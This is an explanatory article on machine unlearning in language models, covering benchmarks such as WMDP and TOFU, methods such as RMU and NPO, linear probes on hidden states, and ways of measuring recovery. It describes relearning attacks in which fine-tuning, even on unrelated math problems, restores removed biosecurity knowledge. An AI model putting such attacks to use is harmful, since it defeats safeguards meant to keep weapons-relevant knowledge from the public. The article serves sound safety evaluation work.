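# Linear probes on activations as predictors of whether unlearned knowledge comes back

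## What is unlearning, and why look inside a model that seems to have forgotten?

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses something it learned from its training data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a language model that has memorised someone's details doesn't store them in one place where an engineer could delete them. Copyright holders have since made similar demands, and safety researchers want models that cannot help anyone build a weapon. The reliable solution is to remove the data and retrain from scratch, but for a large language model this costs far too much to do on request. Unlearning methods instead train the finished model a little further to adjust its weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

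*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, and one of its questions asks which genre the fictitious Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The answer is historical fiction. The original question is open-ended, but suppose it came with four options, A to D, one of which was romance. A language model gives a score to every possible next piece of text, and the usual way to mark a four-choice question is to compare the scores of the four letters and count the highest as the model's answer. Before unlearning, the letter beside historical fiction scores highest. Afterwards the scores no longer favour it, and the top-scoring option may be romance, or historical fiction by luck. One answer therefore shows very little, but over several hundred questions a model with nothing to go on gets about 25% right, which is the chance level for a four-choice test.

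Real methods get close to it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights. Its accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

### Forget sets, reference models and benchmarks

The forget set is the data whose content a model should lose, and the retain set is the data whose content it should keep. If Montenegro is one of the authors to forget, the questions and answers about her belong to the forget set, and those about the authors to keep belong to the retain set. The original model still gives the answers in the forget set, and applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. Researchers also train a retain-only model in the same way as the original but without the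 forget set, to see how a model behaves when it never learned that data. Some papers call it the gold or retrained model.

A model that has never learned a fact seldom scores zero when asked about it. Maini and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer's wording a model reproduces. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on their questions about invented authors before it was trained on any information about them, presumably because a fluent guess shares many words with the right answer. After that training, it scored 0.98. An unlearned model that scored 0 would be well below the level of a model that had never learned about the authors, and the low score would be a sign that it had been altered.

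Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence on unlearning, and they differ in whether a retain-only model is practical to train. TOFU has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. A model can have learned about these authors only from the benchmark's fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset), so a retain-only model requires just one more short training run.

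*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, with one half drawn from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the other from the Harry Potter books. In the news half, the forget and retain sets are separate batches of articles, and a typical question asks what post a Scottish politician has just taken up. In the books half, the forget set is the novels and the retain set is articles from a fan-written wiki, so the model should lose the text but keep general knowledge of the fictional world. *MUSE* also compares unlearned models with a retrained one.

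WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security with four-choice questions written by specialists. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the publicly released set. The questions are not used for unlearning. For biology, the forget set is a collection of research papers on related subjects, chosen in the hope that forgetting generalises to the questions. WMDP has no natural retain-only model, because knowledge of virology is scattered throughout a model's pretraining data.

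Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, make the same distinction in different terms. They class TOFU and the news half of MUSE as closer to "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, and WMDP as unlearning proper, which aims to remove a whole body of knowledge. The distinction matters when measuring how much knowledge has come back. With TOFU, an experimenter can give the retain-only model the same further training as the unlearned one and see how much a model that never had the knowledge would learn from it. With WMDP, the comparison needs a substitute for the retain-only model.

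### The methods

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. Because the loss has no upper limit, the procedure has no natural stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models under plain gradient ascent soon wrote gibberish and lost their general usefulness. To counter this, GradDiff (short for gradient difference) raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

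Zhang and colleagues proposed a gentler version of gradient ascent called negative preference optimization (NPO). It adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse answer, which here is the one from the forget set. Each update points in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but is scaled by a multiplier that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer's probability falls below its level in the original model. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model because, in their analysis, it led to wasted updates on answers that were already easy to forget.

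"I don't know" training is the simplest of these methods. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of a hundred ways of saying "I don't know" and trained the model on those pairs together with the retain set.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works further inside the model, on its hidden states. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a hidden state, which is a list of usually several thousand numbers. Each layer computes its update from the hidden states of the layer below, including those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. The scores for A, B, C and D in the Montenegro question therefore all come from one hidden state, the one after the last layer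 at the last token before the answer. Earlier layers may carry information that does not affect those scores.

RMU trains the model to move its hidden states at a chosen layer towards a random direction on forget-set text, while keeping them where they were on retain-set text. Li and colleagues' 29.3% comes from an early form of the method named CUT, which takes its direction from the difference between prompts that cast the model as a novice and as an expert. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) presents Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which compares how probable the model finds each next word after a prefix that introduces a novice and after one that introduces an expert. ELM then trains the model to favour the novice's words whenever the forgotten subject comes up.

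The two are hard to tell apart by test score. Gandikota and colleagues started with a Zephyr-7B that answered 64.4% of the biosecurity questions correctly. RMU lowered its score to 30.5%, and ELM lowered it to 29.7%. They also had each model write about the erased subject and measured how hard the text was for a second language model to predict. The original model's text scored 6.0, ELM's 10.9 and RMU's 24.8, so RMU had left the model far less coherent on the subject than ELM had, at practically the same accuracy. Across 12 methods and four models, Ataee and Triantafillou also found that similar forgetting scores accompanied quite different changes to the weights' sensitivity.

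### Suppression and removal

A low score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge (removal), or that the knowledge is still in the weights but something stops it from reaching the output (suppression). Removal has a formal standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a procedure whose result follows the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the forget set, and approximate unlearning as one that comes within a stated distance of it. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing the likelihood of certain outputs, RMU and its relatives as obfuscating internal states, and "I don't know" training as teaching refusal. This classification is based on what each method is meant to do, so it doesn't show how much knowledge a given model has lost. The survey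 *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, at which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but still there.

A small experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows what suppression looks like. After unlearning, the model was bad at answering a question that asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The experimenters then gave it the stock opening of the answer, up to the word "is" and without the name. The model filled in the right name about nine times in ten, so training had mostly taught it not to begin the sentence.

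Whether a model seems to have forgotten can also depend on the test. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined a public model that its makers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model scored 77% below the original on the makers' own measure, which grades how well a model continues passages from the stories, but slightly above the original on short trivia questions about the books.

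More and better questions would have caught both cases, and good evaluations now include paraphrases, translations and adversarial prompts. But an output test still records only the model's answers to the prompts someone thought to try, and models with very different internals can give the same answers. A model with no trace of Carmen Montenegro's genre, a model that carries the genre through most of its layers but loses it near the top, and a model that defaults to A would all score 25%. Comparing the scores with those of a retain-only model is a stricter check because it exposes blanket refusals and unusual failures to answer, but it still compares only outputs.

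Fine-tuning adds to the problem because it changes the weights. A test of the current model doesn't show how the slightly different model produced by twenty more training steps will behave. Ataee and Triantafillou list ways other researchers have brought back supposedly forgotten material: training on harmless text, training on neighbouring facts, rounding the weights to fewer digits, and in one case a single step of fine-tuning.

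### What a reading could be good for

A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for attempts to bring back unlearned knowledge and withdraw the model if one succeeds. It can't do this after publishing the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that once people can download a model, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can then fine-tune it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them, even though their developers often report resistance to thousands of training examples.

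The direct way to find out whether a model will relearn what it was made to forget is to attack it before release. This is worth doing, but the result depends on the attacker's data, learning rate and persistence, and a developer with dozens of candidate models would have to repeat the attack on each one. Reading the hidden states takes much less compute. The developer runs the forget-set questions through the model once, saves the hidden states, and trains a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from them. Other readings need no training, such as applying the model's own output matrix to a middle layer. If these readings could distinguish the models that will soon relearn from those that will not, the developer could discard the worst candidates early and attack only the rest.

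Readings of a model's internal activations cannot guarantee that unlearned knowledge will stay gone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which the internal representation is exactly independent of the answers, yet one step of fine-tuning restores them. Such readings can still be useful forecasts if they are right often enough, which has to be tested by experiment. For years few people ran that experiment. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that researchers had compared internal readings with the same model's behaviour at the same moment. That comparison shows that a trace of the knowledge exists, but not whether the knowledge will return. The question is therefore whether a reading taken before an attack predicts what comes back after it.

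## How is a linear probe trained on an unlearned model?

A linear probe is separate from the language model whose hidden states it reads, and it learns from examples with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, counts probes among the field's most widely used tools.

### The procedure

The experimenter first freezes the unlearned model's weights. If they could change, training on the forget-set questions would teach the model the answers again, and the experiment would measure relearning.

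Next, the experimenter runs every question through the model once and saves the hidden states. The model doesn't have to write an answer. For a four-choice question, experimenters usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the only position that can draw on the whole question and all its options. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. *ICCU* (2026) reports that WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so saving one hidden state per layer for every question takes about a third of a gigabyte.

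The experimenter then picks a layer and splits the questions into a training set and a test set. From the hidden state *h* of a question, the probe computes a probability for each letter:

p = softmax(W·h + b)

W holds one row of 4,096 weights per letter, b holds one constant per letter, and softmax turns the four resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe has 16,388 adjustable numbers, compared with seven billion in the model. With only two possible answers, one row of weights is enough, and the method is ordinary logistic regression.

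Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ + λ‖W‖²

The first term averages over the n training questions, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the right answer to question i. A probe that gives four letters equal probability has a loss of 1.39 per question, while one that gives the right letter a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights by adding up the squares of all the weights and multiplying the sum by a chosen constant λ.

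Finally, the experimenter measures the probe's accuracy on the held-out test questions and repeats the process with a new probe at every layer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical procedure, although its probes are applied to reasoning steps rather than forgotten facts. It fits a regularised logistic regression at each layer on 80% of the data, tests it on the other 20%, and fixes the random seed so that others can reproduce the split.

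If the test accuracy is clearly above a suitable baseline, the answer is linearly decodable at that layer, but the model may not be using it. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### What should the probe predict?

A linear probe can only predict classes that appeared in its training data. It could be trained to recognise historical fiction using some of TOFU's invented authors and then tested on the hidden states for Carmen Montenegro, because several authors can share a genre. It couldn't predict her full name, which no other author has. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, since every question has the same few possible answers.

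The most common target for WMDP is the letter of the correct option. Chance accuracy is then the same for the probe as for the model's own answers, so the two scores are easy to compare. But the letter is an arbitrary label. B may be the right answer to both a question about a virus and a question about a toxin, even though the two facts are unrelated. The probe applies the same row of weights for B to every question, so it can't determine from the options alone which one is correct. The model must already have compared the options with information it has stored and represented the result, "B", at the position where the probe reads. A model could still retain the fact but fail to make this comparison, in which case a letter probe would score at chance.

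A low score on a letter probe is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly objects that unlearning only has to change the ranking of a few candidates at one position to make a model fail a multiple-choice test. Its alternative is a generative probe, which decodes free text from the hidden states.

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) trained its four-way probe on the unlearned model's output scores instead of its hidden states. Such a probe can recover the correct answer if the model avoids choosing it in some regular way, but not if the information is lost halfway through the layers. The output scores are a linear function of the final hidden state (after a rescaling step), so a linear probe on that state could detect anything this probe can.

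The second kind of target is whether a given answer is correct. The experimenter puts one candidate answer after the question, reads the hidden state at the end, and trains the probe to predict whether the answer is right, so the model no longer has to match an answer to a letter. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, used this design on a Llama-2-7B that they had trained on random labels to make it forget skills such as answering science questions.

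Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, describe the design more fully, but for ordinary models rather than unlearned ones. For each question, they took the correct answer and one wrong answer, preferably one the model itself had given. They trained a logistic regression at every layer and used a separate development set to choose the layer that best ranked right answers above wrong ones. For the smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, they reported a probe score of 84% on facts about things named only once in the training data, while the model answered 54% of those questions correctly.

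Those two percentages measure different things. The probe score is the average probability of "true" that the probe gave to the correct answers, not its accuracy. A probe that gave every answer, right or wrong, a 90% probability of being true would score 90%. Ye and colleagues also tried a small classifier that gives each of the four options a truth score and picks the highest, so its choices can be compared directly with the model's. It was right on 76% of the same rare facts.

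The truth target also has a weakness, because wrong answers may sound wrong. Ye and colleagues tested the four-option classifier on two sets of questions about events after the model's training data ended. The classifier picked the right option 35% of the time on one set and 53% on the other, while the model scored 34% and 33%. The model can't have stored those facts, so the classifier was presumably responding to something else, such as how plausible each option sounded. Recognising an answer also differs from recalling it. The model is given the right answer when a truth probe is applied, so the probe may succeed even when the model could never have produced that answer unaided.

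A two-way choice is simpler. Lynch and colleagues had 1,239 trivia questions about Harry Potter, each with one right and one wrong answer, and they randomised the order so that position didn't reveal which was right. They also wrote an easy and a hard version of each wrong answer. The hard versions were more plausible and closer to the world of the books, so choosing correctly took more detailed knowledge. As with four letters, a probe for A or B depends on the model having already compared the options. Chance accuracy is 50%, which leaves a smaller range between guessing and full knowledge.

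### How many questions are enough?

Training on 80% of WMDP's biology questions gives the probe 1,018 examples, each a point in 4,096-dimensional space. When there are more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random letters. We therefore can't learn anything about the model from a perfect score on the training questions.

The result depends on regularisation and held-out data. Many sets of weights fit the training questions equally well. Regularisation adds a penalty, scaled by λ, that favours smaller weights, which tend to rely on patterns that many questions share. If λ is too small, the probe memorises its examples and fails on new ones, and if it is too large, the probe misses a faint signal. Choosing λ on the test questions would make the final score too high, so careful studies keep a third group of questions for such choices.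 Zhang, Choshen and Andreas used a penalty of this kind to limit memorisation, and also stopped training early based on a validation set.

The test score is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of questions. If a probe answers each question correctly with probability *p*, the standard error of its accuracy over *n* test questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). Holding out 20% of the biology questions leaves about 255 for testing. With four options per question, the standard error at chance is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 255), or 2.7 percentage points. A probe that performs at chance will therefore score between about 20% and 30% in 19 cases out of 20, so a score of 28% is not evidence of hidden knowledge, even though it is above the 25% baseline.

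The table below gives the same calculation for each part of WMDP, using the question counts in *ICCU*.

| Subject | Questions | Test questions (20% held out) | Standard error at chance | Test questions (half held out) | Standard error at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 255 | 2.7 points | 636 | 1.7 points |
| Computer security | 1,987 | 397 | 2.2 points | 993 | 1.4 points |
| Chemistry | 408 | 82 | 4.8 points | 204 | 3.0 points |

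*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* held out half the questions, which makes the score more precise but leaves fewer examples for training the probe. Cross-validation is a compromise that divides the questions into, say, five parts and trains five probes, each tested on the part it wasn't trained on, so that every question counts once towards the score. For biology, this would reduce the standard error to roughly 1.2 points.

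Probing many layers makes false positives more likely. If 32 independent probes all performed at chance on 255 questions, the highest score would average nearly 31%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real effect is smaller, but the highest score from a sweep still needs a stricter threshold than the score of a single probe.

TOFU is harder to probe because its forget sets are small, and the smallest has only 40 questions. Holding out a fifth of them would leave eight test questions, so even if every question had four options, chance accuracy would have a standard error of 15 points. The questions also aren't independent. If one question about Montenegro's novels is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe may learn to link her name with the answer. It is safer to keep all the questions about one author on the same side of the split.

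### Fresh and transferred probes

Experimenters can train a fresh probe on the hidden states of the unlearned model. They can also use a transferred probe, which they train on the original model's hidden states and then apply to the unlearned model without changing the probe's weights.

The fresh probe can adapt to the changes unlearning made to the hidden states, so it is the more sensitive of the two. However, its training labels are the forgotten answers, so it may learn some of the task from them. In an experiment with an image classifier, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that a fresh probe recognised 45.1% of the pictures in a class that was absent from the network's training data.

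The transferred probe never trains on the unlearned model, so it can't make up for information lost there. If it still works, the answers are still in much the same form as before. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base models and applied them to the chat versions, which refuse certain questions. In some cases the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained directly on the chat models, and in others they did much worse. Chat training isn't unlearning, but these results show that a linear probe can keep working after a good deal of further training.

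A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Suppose that unlearning only added the same vector *v* to the hidden state of every forget-set question. The transferred probe's scores would then shift by the same amount, W·v, on every question. If the shift were large, the probe would pick the same letter every time and accuracy would drop to about 25%, although no information had been lost. A fresh probe could get every answer back by changing only its four constants. RMU similarly pushes hidden states on forget-set text towards one random direction, though its real effect is messier than a constant shift.

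Training a fresh probe on each model avoids this difficulty. Lynch and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the original model and of the model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, then compared their accuracies. Because each probe is trained on its own model's activations with the same labels, a difference in accuracy is more likely to come from the models.

Another way to keep the forgotten answers out of the probe's training is to train it on the unlearned model using only material the model was meant to keep. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) did this with sequences generated by an artificial grammar, some of whose rules the network was supposed to lose. The probe was trained to read a hidden symbol from sequences that used only the kept rules, then tested on the same symbol where a deleted rule had produced it. It could succeed only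 if the network still represented the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones. With TOFU, the equivalent would be to train the probe to read genres on the authors to keep and test it on the authors to forget. A constant shift in activations on forget-set text alone would also make this probe fail.

### Readings that need few labels or none

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without using correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Does Carmen Montenegro mainly write historical fiction? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". Exactly one of them is true. The method saves the model's hidden state for each statement, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe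 can't simply detect which word came last.

The probe has the same form as logistic regression and gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second part penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. The loss is the same if the two answers swap places, so the method finds a direction but not which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one. Lynch and colleagues used the labels of their training questions only to decide which end means "true".

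Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, using 60% of each for training and 40% for testing. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one label, were right 67.2% of the time. A logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, about 12 points above the method, which uses no labels. In one test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's. This is close to what one would want from a probe on an unlearned model, whose output can't be trusted.

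CCS can learn a feature other than truth, because other features can also satisfy its loss. For example, a probe could call "Yes" true whenever the question mentions a woman and "No" true whenever it doesn't. Its two probabilities would always add up to 1 and it would always be confident, so its loss would be zero, even though its output wouldn't depend on the correct answer. Lynch and colleagues suspected a problem like this when their unsupervised probes did much worse at some layers than at others. Results can also depend on the random starting point. Burns and colleagues ran each search ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed this dependence by recasting the search as an equation with an exact solution, at similar accuracy. Someone still has to write the questions, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic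 Interpretability* (2025) notes that CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the hidden state at a middle layer and applies the model's own output matrix to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

scores = W_U·h

W_U is the output matrix, and the result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. For an open-ended question about Montenegro's genre, an experimenter could check how highly "historical" ranks at each layer. If it ranks near the top at layer 20 and drops by layer 32, the model has retrieved the answer and then lost or suppressed it. The lens isn't trained, so it can't have learned the answer itself. It also works on questions without answer options.

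However, the output matrix is designed for the last layer. Barez and colleagues warn that earlier layers may arrange the same information differently, so the lens can show noise even when the answer is present. The lens also reads only one token at a time. If the tokenizer splits a rare word such as "photoperiodism" into pieces, a high score for "photo" could point to many other words.

A variant called the tuned lens corrects for differences between layers by learning a linear adjustment and a constant for each layer. It is trained to match the model's final output, which is reasonable for an ordinary model. But unlearning changes that output, so a tuned lens fitted to an unlearned model on forget-set questions would learn to reproduce the wrong answers, even at layers where the right one was still readable.

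## How is later recovery measured?

A linear probe gives each unlearned model a score, for example 45% accuracy at layer 20. Recovery is the return of forget-set answers to the model's output. To test whether the probe score predicts recovery, an experimenter must also measure recovery in the same model after someone has tried to bring the knowledge back.

Fine-tuning can raise test scores even if the model has not regained what it forgot. It can teach the model facts it never knew, or repair general damage caused by unlearning. A good measure of recovery has to separate these effects from the return of forgotten knowledge.

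### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the facts to be forgotten into two groups, T and V. They unlearned both groups, fine-tuned the model on T alone, and tested it on V. If they had tested it on the same facts they used for fine-tuning, a high score would have meant little, because the model would have just seen the answers.

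If unlearning mostly trained the model to withhold answers on a subject, training it to answer some of the questions (T) should make it answer the rest (V) as well, whereas training on T can't restore V if the facts were erased. This reasoning only holds when the facts in T don't help the model guess those in V. For one dataset, Deeb and Roger therefore paired random names with random birth years and trained the model on the pairs before unlearning. Their other datasets tested knowledge from pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and WMDP questions on biology and computer security. Many WMDP questions overlap, and strictly filtering out those that shared information reduced a set of 3,260 to 785.

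The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger unlearned on plain text but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a model that has forgotten a fact should fail in any format. They summarised each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning)

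The rate was at least 88% for every method tested, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. The rate is a percentage of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning on T, though people often quote the 88% as a percentage of the accuracy before unlearning.

Deeb and Roger checked the design with two control models. The first had never learned the random birthdays, and after fine-tuning its best score on V was 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Part of that difference may come from keeping the best result over several learning rates and six passes through the data, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The second model was certain to still contain the facts after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly, and then unlearned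 them by changing only the upper half, which left the lower layers as they were. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 32%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 92%.

Recovery on V shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, but a low score on V doesn't show that it was gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and training on T might then leave V hidden.

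### What later methods changed

The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused the split on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 64.0% of the paper's WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning. One method it started from, MLP Breaking, trains part of each layer to produce outputs unlike its original ones on forget-set text. MLP Breaking alone lowered accuracy to 29.9%, but fine-tuning on T raised accuracy to 58.8%. The paper then combined MLP Breaking with two techniques that keep unlearning away from patterns shared by many texts. With this combination, accuracy was 22.8% after unlearning and 26.4% after fine-tuning, which is close to chance, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. On computer security questions, fine-tuning raised the combination's accuracy from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with 57.6%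 for the original model.

Research on probes needs this kind of variation. If every unlearned model recovered almost completely, a probe would have no differences to predict.

The amount of recovery also depends on which facts the experimenter uses for fine-tuning. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) divided the forget set into parts and unlearned them in stages. With three parts, A, B and C, they first trained the model to forget A and keep B and C, then to forget A and B and keep C, and finally to forget all three. When they applied this to RMU on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on B brought back C but not A. Testing only on A would therefore make the method look much more robust than testing on C. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by trying every possible subset.

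The format of the fine-tuning data also affected recovery. Replacing multiple-choice questions with ordinary text on the same subjects raised recovery from standard RMU by 5% on average. For the staged version, it raised recovery by 10% when the model was fine-tuned on later parts and tested on earlier ones. Recovery scores are therefore comparable only between models that have gone through the same procedure.

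### Recovery rate, excess recovery and steps to recover

An invented example shows how the common measures differ. Three models take a four-choice test on V before and after the same fine-tuning on T.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 72% |
| Unlearned | 28% | 61% |
| Retain-only | 26% | 34% |

The recovery rate is 61/72, or 85%. This measure doesn't correct for guessing, so a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 25/72, or 35%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives (61 − 25)/(72 − 25), or 77%. The correction matters most when recovery is low. For example, the best biology result of Xiao and colleagues, 26.4%, is 41% of the model's accuracy before unlearning but barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

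Excess recovery subtracts what a model without the knowledge would have gained:

excess recovery = (unlearned model's gain) − (retain-only model's gain)

In the example, this is (61 − 28) − (34 − 26), or 25 percentage points. The retain-only model gained 8 points though it had never learned the facts, perhaps because it got better at multiple-choice tests or because T contained hints about V. Only the other 25 points of the unlearned model's 33-point gain suggest that it had kept some knowledge of the facts.

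WMDP has no retain-only model for comparison, so the measurement has to rely on the split between T and V. If T contains no clues to V, a model that never had the knowledge should gain very little, and the unlearned model's own gain is close to its excess recovery. The 31.2% result on random birthdays supports this for one dataset. The assumption is harder to confirm for biology, where knowing one fact often helps with another.

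Steps to recover is the number of weight updates a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy. Experimenters usually fine-tune on the same forgotten material they test. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 60% after 40 updates and the retain-only model after 400. The unlearned model needed a tenth as many updates, so it had probably kept something useful. We couldn't conclude this from the 40 updates alone, because a model might learn easy facts that quickly from scratch. Deeb and Roger raise this objection, and add that some defences work by slowing down fine-tuning. A model with such a defence could need many updates even if it had kept the knowledge.

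Many experiments report only the unlearned model's gain. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned each of their unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set and measured how far its accuracy rose. A small gain has several possible causes. One method, Obliviate, left Llama-3.1-8B at 70.0% on the biology questions, essentially its accuracy before unlearning. Fine-tuning raised this only to 70.7%, because the model had forgotten almost nothing. Gradient ascent damaged the same model so badly that it scored 24.7% both before and after fine-tuning. Comparisons of probe scores with gains have to treat these cases separately, or a probe that correctly finds the answers in the Obliviate model will appear to have predicted badly.

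Even among models that did forget, similar gains can lead to very different final accuracies. Xiao and colleagues tested two methods on biology whose models gained 7.3 and 7.6 points after fine-tuning, but the first model ended at 39.5% and the second at 29.7%. The gain measures only how much fine-tuning changed the accuracy, not the accuracy an attacker would end up with.

### Unrelated data and changed prompts

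Fine-tuning on unrelated data largely avoids teaching the model the answers. In a 2026 experiment, an independent researcher fine-tuned six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each version had been made to forget WMDP's biology material by a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. In the table below, IDK-AP is a form of "I don't know" training, and ILU is an addition to another method's training objective.

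| Unlearning method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

RMU gives the clearest result. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model regained 92% of the accuracy it had lost, while its general knowledge declined slightly. School mathematics contains no virology, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the model the answers.

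Fine-tuning on unrelated data, unlike fine-tuning on T, tests whether the effect of unlearning survives ordinary further training, which a user might do without meaning to restore the knowledge. A model could pass this test and still recover quickly when someone trains it on biology. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions while keeping its other outputs close to those of the original. They report little recovery after fine-tuning on other topics or on the retain set, and little or none on held-out facts after fine-tuning on part of the forget set.

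Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it tests what the model can already produce. Singh and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases of each question and also asked them after a few questions and answers from the retain set. A second language model judged the responses, and a fact counted as forgotten only if the unlearned model failed every version of the question. This raised unlearned models' accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% compared with asking each question once.

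It also raised the original model's accuracy by 31%, so much of the increase may come from giving a model more attempts. The original model is needed as a comparison here too. The scoring rule would not work for multiple-choice tests, because 15 independent guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Singh and colleagues used open-ended questions about little-known facts, which are much harder to get right by luck.

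Paraphrased prompts and linear probes are both used without changing the model's weights. A probe that predicts which facts a paraphrase will bring out may therefore still fail to predict which ones return after fifty fine-tuning updates.

### Repaired models

The GradDiff row in the table shows why experimenters need to measure general accuracy. The model started at 24.9% on MMLU, which is chance level. Training on mathematics raised its biology score by 27.7 points and its MMLU score by 29.8. The low biology score had been part of a general collapse, which fine-tuning partly repaired.

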